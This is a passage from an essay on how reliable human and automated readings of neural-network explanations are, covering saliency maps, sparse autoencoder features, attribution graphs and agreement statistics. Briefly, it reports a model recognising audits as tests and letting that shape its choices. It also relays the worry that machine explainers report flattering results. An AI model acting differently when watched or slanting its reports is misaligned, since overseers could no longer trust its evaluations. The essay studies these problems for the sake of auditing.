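# How reliable are human judgments of neural network explanations?

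## What people inspect, and what it means to read it well

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that training sets automatically. Engineers decide how the network learns, but they don't write the rules it ends up following, and nobody can work out those rules by looking through its weights, which number in the billions for a large network. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover the rules. Much of its work ends with a person looking at something, such as a picture or a page of text snippets, and deciding what the network is doing. That person is the *reader*, and their conclusion is the *reading*.

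In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to the first successes of deep learning. In 2014 researchers made pictures of what the layers of an image network responded to, and found edges in the early layers and more complicated patterns deeper in. Others went through the units of text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Researchers still largely work by looking and describing what they see, though the things they look at have changed.

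### Four kinds of material

A *saliency map* is a heatmap over an image that marks the parts that supposedly mattered most to a network's prediction. Google PAIR's interactive tutorial *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* describes two ways to make one. The slow way is to cover a small patch of the image with a black box, run the network again to see how much the prediction changes, and repeat for every patch. The fast way uses the gradient, which gives, for all pixels at once, how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a network labels a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge "bridge" and the map highlights the towers and cables, a reader would naturally conclude that the network used them to recognise the bridge.

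A *feature visualisation* is a synthetic image made to activate one unit in a network as strongly as possible. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. Software starts from random noise rather than a photograph and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise that number. For a unit that responds to suspension bridges, the result might be a dreamlike tangle of pylons and cables, from which the reader concludes that the unit detects bridges.

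Single units often respond to several unrelated things, especially in language models, so researchers now look for *features*: directions or units inside the network that are active on some inputs and may stand for a concept. A common tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that splits the first one's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Write $x$ for the list of activations at one point in a language model as it processes one token (a word or a piece of one). The autoencoder approximates it as

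$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term punishes poor reconstruction. The second punishes heavy use of features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. The largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so people inspecting the features could not see up to 35% of it.

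These features have no names until a reader names them. The reader does this by looking at a *feature dashboard*, a page that shows the text on which the feature is most active, statistics about its activations, and its effect on the model's output. For one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, the top snippets all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. In one, somebody wants to reach it before sunset, and in another, somebody compares a different bridge's colour to it. The reader concludes that this is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and people still call it that.

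The fourth kind of material is the *circuit* diagram, a drawing of a small part of the network that supposedly carries out one behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the *attribution graph*, a circuit diagram for a single prompt. They first train a stand-in for part of the model, built from features like those above. They then run it on the prompt and estimate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. The graph's nodes are the features, and its edges are the estimated effects. The full graph is far too big to inspect, so an algorithm prunes it, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

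That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people label features by hand and merge related ones into *supernodes*. In one prompt about an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms. The researchers merged them because all that mattered was that the word begins with D. The reader finally sees a handful of labelled boxes and arrows. If a prompt asked which city the Golden Gate Bridge is in, the diagram might run from a "Golden Gate Bridge" box to a "San Francisco" box to the answer, and the reader would conclude that the model reached the answer by that route.

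### Plausible and false

Each of these conclusions goes beyond what is on the page. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard terms for this gap. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about reoffending along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

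The bridge feature shows how easily a sensible reading can go wrong. To test the label, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active, from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly fits). The scores were high where the feature was strongly active. They fell where it was weakly active, as the text shifted to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

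*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reading posted soon after the paper, estimates by eye from the published graph that strong activations make up under 10% of the feature's total. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". By *Scaling Monosemanticity*'s own scoring, the bridge is irrelevant to the median piece of text where the feature is active at all.

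The estimate is rough, and Templeton and colleagues fairly reply that the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. But the feature never gets that strong without intervention, so the experiment mainly supports the claim that very strong activation means the bridge. It is weak evidence for what most people would take from the label, that the feature is active when the text is about the bridge and inactive otherwise. That claim is false if the critic's estimate is even roughly right.

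The reverse claim is that any mention of the bridge activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and each time this feature was the most active on average. That is encouraging, but the check covered only a handful of sentences, all with the bridge as their main subject.

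Everything on the dashboard was accurate, including the top snippets, but the reader mistakenly treated those snippets as typical. Google PAIR has a similar case with saliency maps. One of its image classifiers tells cats from dogs by the animal's colour, yet its maps highlight the face and body, as a person would hope. The fur is on the body, so the map is arguably right about where the network gets its information, but it can't show what information the network uses from there. Similarly, a network that identified the Golden Gate Bridge purely by its orange paint might produce a map that highlights the towers.

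In other cases the explanation itself is at fault. The stand-in model behind an attribution graph has different internal components from the original model. For an 18-layer test model, the best stand-in predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues add corrections so that the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but two systems can give the same output for different reasons. So they also change features inside the original model and check whether the downstream effects match the graph's predictions. They call this agreement mechanistic faithfulness. The effects mostly match the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

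Jacovi and Goldberg say that asking people cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so their judgments can only measure plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) says that researchers often measure plausibility by asking people or by comparing the model's highlights with highlights that people drew.

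An explanation can also help people do better work without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights bear no relation to how the model reached its answers.

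This is a strong argument against polling readers about explanations, but a much weaker one against testing what readers conclude. "This feature is active only on text about the bridge" is a claim about the network, and anyone can test it by collecting text on which the feature is active. Such a test could prove the reader wrong, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any check of an explanation be able to refute it. The result can also be a matter of degree, which is how Jacovi and Goldberg themselves want faithfulness treated. The bridge label needs a graded answer because it fits the feature's strongest activations well and its weaker ones poorly.

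### Four questions about a reader

Because readings are claims that can be right or wrong, we can evaluate readers as we would radiologists or wine tasters. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often independent readers reach the same judgment on the same material, and accuracy is how often they are right. Bias occurs when expectations influence their judgments, for example when they read the same dashboard differently because the accompanying story has changed. *Calibration* is how well their confidence matches their accuracy. A calibrated reader who is 80% sure of each of a hundred readings is right about eighty times.

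People often use agreement between readers as a substitute for accuracy, because they can measure it without knowing the correct answer. But readers who see the same unrepresentative sample can agree on a wrong answer. For example, two readers might open the bridge dashboard separately, look at the same top snippets, and both wrongly write "active only on text about the Golden Gate Bridge".

A little arithmetic shows how general the problem is. Let two readers answer yes-or-no questions, each with probability $p$ of being right, and let their errors be independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

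$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two readers answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is 0.82 at both $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$, so readers who are wrong 90% of the time agree as often as readers who are right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects for chance agreement, cannot distinguish these two cases. Disagreement is more informative because it limits how accurate the readers can be. When two readers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 40% of the questions, their average accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

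The other properties can also occur without one another. A reader who is right six times in ten and claims to be 60% sure is well calibrated but not very accurate. Someone told in advance that the bridge feature concerns tourist attractions may pay more attention to the weaker snippets about other landmarks and read the feature better as a result. Relying on that reader the next time would still be a mistake, because what they are told in advance might be wrong.

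### Counting hits and false alarms

For safety work, the most useful reading is often simply whether something is wrong with the network. Scoring such readings requires knowing the correct answer, so researchers usually use a *planted fault*, a flaw they put into a network on purpose. Google PAIR made one by training a classifier on pictures in which every cat had a watermark in the corner. The classifier learned to rely on the watermark and classified nearly every unmarked cat as a dog.

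Imagine that a reader inspects 100 image classifiers, and that 20 of them have a fault like this. The counts below are invented.

| | Reader reports a fault | Reader reports no fault | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fault present | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No fault present | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The *detection rate* is the share of real faults that the reader reports, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that the reader wrongly reports as faulty, here 16 out of 80, or 20%. Neither rate means much alone, because a reader could detect every fault by calling every case faulty, or avoid all false alarms by calling every case sound. Overall accuracy is no better as a summary, because this reader gets 78 of the 100 cases right, while someone who called every case sound without looking would get 80.

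How much to trust an alarm also depends on how common faults are. In the table, 14 of the 30 alarms are real. If the same reader inspected 1,000 networks of which only ten were faulty, the same two rates would produce 7 real alarms and 198 false ones.

These error rates matter outside the laboratory because developers now report readings of model internals when they assess their models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of reading, plain-text descriptions of a model's activations, which Anthropic used in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions read plausibly but are sometimes demonstrably false. For example, one might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,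 2026) reports that, for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, readouts of the model's internals in 43% of audit transcripts earned a score that means the model took the situation for a test and let that shape a concrete choice. Those transcripts can't be sorted into the rows of a table like the one above, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their tool indirectly. It detected more suspicion of testing during tests than in ordinary use, and less once they had made the tests more realistic.

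## Three views of what a reading is worth

Few people who read dashboards or circuit diagrams know their own detection rate, and researchers disagree about how to judge what a reading is worth without it. Some hold that a rich enough pattern is already evidence about the network if the reader knows what to look for. Others treat every reading as a guess until someone tests it with an experiment on the network. Still others focus more on the reader than on the individual reading, and would trust readers only as far as their record on cases with known answers allows.

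People who hold these views differ mostly in emphasis. Chris Olah, a leading defender of looking, also co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, which checks its diagrams by changing features inside the model. But the emphasis matters when evidence is limited, for example when an auditor has a suggestive diagram and no time for an experiment.

### Structure as evidence

Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that young fields often begin with observations and only later work out what to measure. Robert Hooke drew cells under a microscope long before anyone counted white blood cells, and spectral lines became quantitative only when Niels Bohr connected them to the orbits of electrons. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at that early stage, since researchers still argue about whether "feature" is the right unit. They don't object to measurement, but they want observations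 to count as results in their own right, and they think researchers who stop looking will fool themselves.

Olah and Jermyn argue in part that numbers can mislead. They use Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Each has 11 points, and in all four the average $x$ is 9, the average $y$ is about 7.5 and the correlation is about 0.82. When graphed, one is a loose cloud around a line, another is a smooth arch, another is a straight line with a single stray point, and in the last all the $x$ values but one are identical. Anyone who looks at the graphs sees these differences immediately, but nobody could recover them from the averages. Olah and Jermyn complain that in some interpretability papers, researchers define a metric, assume that it tracks the property of interest, and then measure it very carefully. Accurate error bars don't help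 if the metric tracks something else.

Their own team made this mistake. The penalty that keeps most of a sparse autoencoder's features at zero also weakens the features that remain. Take a single feature whose direction has length 1 and whose correct activation is $a$. Training minimises

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and the minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the autoencoder understates even a feature that is clearly present. Jermyn and three colleagues tried a different penalty, $(A/B)\tanh(Bf)$. Its slope is $A\,(1-\tanh^2(Bf))$, which is $A$ for a feature near zero and only about 1% of $A$ once $f$ reaches $3/B$. The new penalty therefore pushes barely active features to zero and leaves strong ones almost alone.

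The team reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the new autoencoders did better than the old ones on the usual measures, often by a wide margin. For a given number of active features, the language model kept more of its performance when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. But people who looked at the features found them much harder to interpret. The team eventually traced the problem to features that were active far too often, the worst of them more than 10% of the time. Changing the penalty's two settings and the autoencoder's design didn't fix this, and they put the idea aside.

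Inspection revealed a problem here that the headline numbers didn't show, but this supports a smaller claim than it might seem to. The diagnosis came from measuring how often each feature was active, which somebody could have checked at the start. "Harder to interpret" also depends partly on the readers, since a model can use a feature that baffles everyone. The penalty may not have been at fault either. The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a tanh penalty again, now with a rule that sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero. So inspection correctly showed that those autoencoders were harder to interpret, but it couldn't show why. Another note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal where Anthropic's team publishes, more modestly recommends that researchers keep inspecting features, because the quantity that training minimises tracks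 their usefulness only imperfectly.

Olah and Jermyn also argue that numbers mostly help people choose between ideas they already have. A physicist can design a gravitational-wave measurement to test general relativity against a rival theory, because the two theories predict different values. A physicist in the 1800s who wondered what powers the Sun couldn't design such a test, because the answer depended on nuclear physics, which nobody had thought of. Olah and Jermyn believe interpretability researchers are often in the second physicist's position. They might get a new idea from a detailed picture, but are unlikely to get one from a single number.

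Olah and Jermyn propose using the *signal of structure* to tell a real observation from wishful thinking. This is a pattern that can't come from the measuring tool or any other outside source, and so must reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands what. Hooke's cells qualify, because a lens flare can distort an image but can't fill it with orderly little chambers. Olah and Jermyn also count DeepDream pictures, which software makes by altering an image to excite a network's layers more and more. They include the weights between curve-detecting units in the image network InceptionV1 as well, which they consider too intricate to be noise.

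They add that such a pattern is real even if it was cherry-picked. Hooke's cells were real even if he looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. A calculation for a feature dashboard supports this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one snippet of text in 10,000 mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and that a feature's activity is unrelated to the text's topic. The chance that the ten snippets that activate it most all mention the bridge is then 1 in $10^{40}$. Searching all 34 million features of Claude 3 Sonnet's largest autoencoder for the most striking page would raise this only to about 1 in $3\times10^{32}$, so a reader could still rule out luck.

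Luck is only one alternative explanation. Ten copies of the same web page would also produce ten snippets about the bridge, and a reader has to know the tool well enough to think of that. Someone who has seen many such artifacts is less likely to mistake one for a real finding.

The input is the source of structure that readers most easily forget. Olah and Jermyn point out that most of the rich structure in some saliency maps comes from the photograph. A map with crisp towers and cables may only show that the photograph has towers and cables in it. Researchers check for this by running the same method on a network with randomised weights. Such a map could still be informative, but its user needs another argument or experiment to establish that.

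The tool can add structure of its own. A joint review of circuit research by five organisations, to which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath contributed, gives an example from arithmetic. Attribution graphs of a model adding two numbers contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. Other research suggests that models store numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The stand-in model used to build the graphs is trained to preserve information but not geometry, so it may have broken the helix into pieces. The lookup table is orderly, detailed and certainly not due to chance, but a reader who took it for the model's own method would probably be wrong.

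Even a pattern that passes every check mainly establishes that something is there. Olah and Jermyn make this point about the curve detectors, accepting that people could argue over the interpretation. Most readings also include a claim about what that something is. The ten snippets about the bridge would look the same if the feature responded to San Francisco landmarks generally and to the bridge most strongly, which is close to what Templeton and colleagues found. Olah and Jermyn also admit that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with this kind of research.

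### Readings as hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, think the field already relies too much on visual inspection. Its methods typically give people an intuition about individual examples, such as which parts of an image mattered or what one neuron stands for. Leavitt and Morcos say this has led to illusory progress and sometimes to misleading conclusions. They compare inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people's descriptions of an inkblot mostly reveal what was already on their minds. Attractive pictures add to the problem, because a picture that makes someone say "wow" feels like an insight. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to question that reaction.

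They accept intuition as a starting point, as long as the researcher then commits to a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. For the bridge feature, a very weak hypothesis would be that it has something to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, which almost no result could contradict. A stronger one is that the feature is active when the text is about the bridge and inactive otherwise, and the scores that Templeton and colleagues collected already count against this. An even stronger one is that removing the feature will stop the model from naming San Francisco when someone asks where the bridge is, but won't change its answer about the Eiffel Tower. This prediction could fail in several ways, so a successful test would be informative.

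This is a difficulty for the signal of structure, because someone who finds a pattern they didn't predict hasn't made a prediction that could have failed. Olah and Jermyn reasonably reply that nobody needed to predict cells to be sure they were not noise. That reply supports the claim that there is something to explain, but it does little to support any particular explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg say researchers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by asking people if it looks right, because people who could judge that wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against human answers. Suppose researchers ask people to mark the part of each photograph that shows the cat, and then score saliency maps by how well they match. A faithful map of Google PAIR's watermark classifier would highlight the corner of the picture and score close to zero, while a map that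 wrongly highlighted the cat would get a perfect score. The marked regions show how a person would do the task, but researchers inspect a network because it might do the task differently.

Asking experts doesn't solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work in which even experts put too much trust in the faithfulness of explanations. They would also apply the same tests to claims that a model is interpretable by design as to any others. Many people once thought that attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the other words in its input, showed the model's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on that.

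Jacovi and Goldberg group existing tests by the assumptions behind them. Some researchers assume that two models which always give the same answers must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Others assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, so the explanation shouldn't change much when the input barely changes. A popular test for heatmaps is to erase the parts of the input with the highest scores and see whether the model changes its answer. This assumes that the parts contribute independently. But a network might be able to recognise the Golden Gate Bridge from either its towers or its cables. Erasing only one of them would leave the answer unchanged, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

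Experiments can also mislead, but unlike inspection, their assumptions are explicit enough for others to challenge. An experimenter who suspects that the network has two routes to the answer can erase both at once.

Barez and colleagues stress that a feature can have a clear, coherent meaning and still play no part in what the model does next, a gap that feature dashboards are particularly bad at revealing. When a prompt mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the mention may leave traces in many places in the model's activations, and later layers may use only some of them. An autoencoder could turn an unused trace into a feature with a convincing page of snippets, since the snippets show when the feature is active but not what effect it has. Barez and colleagues think the field's habits encourage the mistake of assuming that a meaningful feature affects the model's behavior, because researchers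 often demonstrate that people understand their explanations and pay less attention to whether the explanations are faithful.

Their remedy is to measure what happens to the model's behaviour when someone interferes with the parts in question. Let $M$ be the model's average score on some behaviour, $M_{\text{without}}$ its score after researchers replace the activations of those parts with neutral reference values, and $M_{\text{only}}$ its score after they do this to everything else. Then

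$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without}}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only}}}{M}$$

Suppose a reader has found a small circuit that supposedly gets the model from "Golden Gate Bridge" to "San Francisco", and that the model normally gives the right answer a probability of 0.8. If this falls to 0.2 without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.75. If the circuit alone yields 0.32, its sufficiency is 0.4, and the reader has found something important but far from the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues also want a measure of specificity, which is the effect on the behaviour in question as a share of the effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If removing the circuit costs 0.6 on the bridge question, 0.1 on the Eiffel Tower and 0.3 on simple arithmetic, its specificity is 0.6. Without this check, a part that the model needs for everything would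 look like a dedicated bridge circuit. (All these numbers are invented.)

Real circuits rarely do well on everything at once, and Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. Several explanations can also remain plausible after careful experiments. Barez and colleagues recount a dispute about small networks that learned to combine the elements of a group, a mathematical system such as the set of all ways to rearrange five objects. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks' method in terms of matrices that stand for the elements. A year later Stander and colleagues argued that this was incomplete and proposed a method based on cosets, the equal-sized subsets into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one that covers them. These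 researchers had small networks, exact mathematics and time, none of which is available to a reader who labels a feature of a commercial language model after a minute with its dashboard.

Lindsey and colleagues see no conflict between observing and testing. They compare "just looking at the data" to the careful cataloguing of finch beaks that inspired the theory of evolution, and say that targeted experiments should then develop and validate what the observer suspects. They treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses about a circuit. Most interpretability researchers would probably accept this as good practice. But nobody can run a careful experiment on every labeled feature, so many readings remain untested while people go on using the labels.

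### Readers as instruments

People trusted thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat. If a thermometer gives the same reading in melting ice every time, its owner can have some confidence in it without knowing why it works. One could treat a person who reads a network the same way, and stop arguing about whether inspection provides real understanding.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that researchers who called a model interpretable were largely relying on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They considered this a reasonable first test, since interpretability is about what people can understand. But the test can't settle whether a model that uses only a few input variables is easier to understand than one that uses a few typical examples to explain its predictions. Both seem understandable, and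 two people who disagree about which is easier have nothing further to appeal to.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking what the explanation is for. Some systems don't need one, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown the system works, as with sorting post or avoiding aircraft collisions. Explanations become useful when nobody can write down everything the system has to get right. In safety, for example, engineers can't list every situation in which a complicated system might fail, so they would like a person to look at its reasoning and notice problems they hadn't listed. If that is the purpose, the natural test is whether people notice those problems.

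The most convincing version of this test uses real users and real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation. They recommend comparing the explanation's benefit with that of explanations people write to help others do the same task, which is a demanding standard. Because experts are expensive, researchers can also give ordinary people simplified tasks, which is called human-grounded evaluation. In one such task, people choose the better of two explanations. In another, *forward simulation*, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a third, they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter it.

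Asking readers to choose the better explanation measures plausibility, so it has all the problems that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Prediction is a better task because the answer can be checked against the network. A reader who thinks the bridge feature is active only on text about the bridge will predict no activity on a passage about the island prison of Alcatraz, and anyone can test that prediction by running the passage through the model.

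Barez and colleagues turn this into two measures. Explanation utility is how much better people predict the model on new inputs with an explanation than without one:

$$P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

Debugging utility is the difference an explanation makes to the probability that people fix an error in the model. Explanation utility is the same difference for the probability that they predict correctly. If people predict correctly 72% of the time with a saliency map and 65% of the time without it, the map's explanation utility is 7 percentage points. The comparison without an explanation is essential because people can achieve most of that 72% by guessing sensibly. The difference can also be negative, which would mean that people did better without the explanation.

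Barez and colleagues would also use Cohen's kappa to measure whether people interpret the same explanation in the same way. They warn that human studies are slow and expensive, and that an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor, or vice versa. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expected such differences, and listed the user's expertise and available time among the factors to study. A utility score therefore depends on both the explanation and the reader. Saliency maps that don't help students in a study might still help specialists, and we can learn little from specialists' scores with saliency maps about how they would do with circuit diagrams.

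Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, apply a similar standard to the whole field. They think an insight about a model should lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, preferably one that someone then tests, and that the result should beat simpler methods. The last condition is hard to meet. In a benchmark they cite, prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. They still see value in exploratory work. They also argue that acting on a finding is a way to check it, because the action is more likely to fail if the finding is an artefact of the method.

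Jacovi and Goldberg would object that a good record doesn't make a reading true. Users of their imaginary system of random highlights would build an excellent record without learning anything about how the model works. An employer who only wants errors caught might not care, but a record is a guide only to cases like the ones that produced it, and a reader who relies on a coincidence can't tell when it has ended. If an update made the system highlight words when the model is wrong and punctuation when it is right, the users would confidently accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Auditors face the same risk with each new model, because their record comes from older networks or planted faults, and the fault they most need to find may be of a kind nobody has seen.

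The answer is presumably to keep testing readers on new and varied cases, which takes time and money. But an auditor with no record of past results is just as uncertain about new faults, and also doesn't know how readers did on the old ones.

### Replacing the human reader

If readers are instruments, they don't obviously have to be human. In automated interpretability, language models write the descriptions of features and often score them too. In the usual procedure, which Barez and colleagues trace to work from 2023, one model takes a sample of the text on which a feature is strongly active and writes a description, such as "Python code that opens files". Another model, given only the description, predicts how active the feature will be on new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, and a low score leads to another attempt. This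 is essentially Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation with a model in place of the human reader.

The main argument for using a machine reader is scale. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to spend one minute on each of the 34 million features of Claude 3 Sonnet's largest autoencoder. A machine reader is also much easier to test than human experts, who probably wouldn't put up with as much testing. Researchers can give the machine thousands of cases with known answers, repeat the test with different settings, and start again when they change the model that does the reading.

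Barez and colleagues are worried about automated readings. A single model that writes every description will make the same kind of mistake throughout, whereas different people's errors are at least somewhat independent. A language model's output may include mainly the results that look good, or match what users seem to want to hear. It also looks thorough and rigorous, so people may trust it too much. If developers use automated readings to improve the models that produce them, the errors could reinforce themselves.

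Barez and colleagues therefore want human experts to review a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones have already passed other checks. For 34 million features, 5% is 1.7 million explanations, or about 14 years of work at a minute each. A random sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the overall share of bad explanations to within about three percentage points, though it would probably contain few or none of the rare features that matter most for safety. Both approaches use human judgment as the standard for judging the machine, so somebody still has to find out how reliable that judgment is.

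### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can check, and six questions matter most.

- What does it show when readers agree? An overwhelming pattern ought to strike everyone who sees it, so anyone who trusts the signal of structure should worry if competent readers disagree. People who want experiments will be less impressed by agreement, since everyone may have looked at the same misleading page.
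- Do readings track the network? If readers see much the same thing in a trained network and in one with randomised weights, they can't be seeing what the network learned.
- Do readings help people predict what the network will do? An explanation could be faithful and still too complicated for anyone to use. It could also be unfaithful and help anyway.
- What does expectation do? If Leavitt and Morcos are right about the inkblot, readers who hear a different story about the same page will see something different in it. Structure as plain as Hooke's cells should survive a misleading story.
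- Does expertise help? The case for looking depends on a trained eye, but practice without feedback might only make people more confident. For machine readers the question is whether they match human experts or merely work faster.
- Do inspectors find real faults, and how often do they report faults in a network that is sound? An auditor could understand a great deal about a network and still miss the one thing wrong with it.

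## Do readers agree with one another?

Suppose two people look at the same 100 feature dashboards and decide whether each feature is interpretable, meaning that it represents one clear thing. Each says yes to 90 of them, and they give the same answer on 86. Most of that agreement could be due to chance, because two people who each said yes to 90 features at random would agree on about 82.

### Agreement beyond chance

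Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the share of cases on which two readers agree, and $p_e$ for the share on which they would agree by chance. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is $(0.86 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.22. The full counts show why kappa is so low.

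| | Reader B: interpretable | Reader B: not interpretable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reader A: interpretable | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Reader A: not interpretable | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Reader A rejects ten features, and reader B accepts seven of those ten. The two agree mainly because they both accept nearly every feature. Their answers would be of little help in filtering out meaningless features.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. If each reader had said yes to 50 features instead of 90, the same 86 agreements would give a kappa of 0.72. Some researchers therefore prefer a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which estimates chance agreement in a way that depends less on the mix of answers. For the 100 dashboards, it is about 0.83. *CAVE* (2025), a dataset of photographs with something odd in them, uses Gwet's coefficient for ratings that are mostly alike. Both calculations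 are correct and differ only in what they assume about guessing, so a coefficient is hard to interpret without the counts behind it.

This simple form of kappa is for labels. If readers give scores from 1 to 5, it counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa fixes this by counting larger gaps more heavily. Researchers also use a correlation, which measures whether two readers put the features in a similar order. A correlation can hide a difference in standards, because it stays at 1 even if one reader always scores two points lower than the other.

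Krippendorff's alpha is useful for more than two readers, missing ratings, or scales of different kinds. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Agreement depends on the question as well as on the readers. Krippendorff considered an alpha of 0.667 the lowest that supports even tentative conclusions. In *SAGE* (2026), a dataset of annotated endoscopy images, alpha was 0.757 for counting polyps but 0.512 for naming the part of the gut in view. In *MedTutor* (2026), two board-certified radiologists reached 0.661 when rating one set of textbook summaries but 0.048 when rating multiple-choice questions.

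### Finding the intruder

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured agreement using a task that has a right answer. They trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model and sorted the text that activated each feature into ten groups by activation strength.

1. Software picks one of the ten groups at random and takes four snippets from it, each 32 tokens long.
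2. It adds a fifth snippet, the intruder, on which other features are active but this one isn't.
3. It highlights the tokens that activated the feature. In the intruder it highlights about as many tokens at random, so that the highlighting doesn't give the answer away.
4. The reader sees all five snippets and picks the intruder.

For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a reader might see four snippets about the bridge and one about tax law, and have to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves, with the features shuffled so they rarely saw the same one many times in a row. They averaged 65% accuracy over 56 features, and 78% for the strongest activations. Their accuracy was over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven.

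Two people also did the task on a smaller set of 40 features. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87, meaning that features one person found easy were generally easy for the other too. However, each feature came with only three to five tests. With three tests, a reader can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the score for each feature is very rough.

In fact, 0.87 is suspiciously high for so few tests. Suppose the two readers are equally skilled, and that their true accuracy varies from feature to feature with mean $\mu$ and variance $V$. If they see different tests, $n$ per feature, their scores should correlate at about

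$$\frac{V}{V + \frac{\mu(1-\mu) - V}{n}}$$

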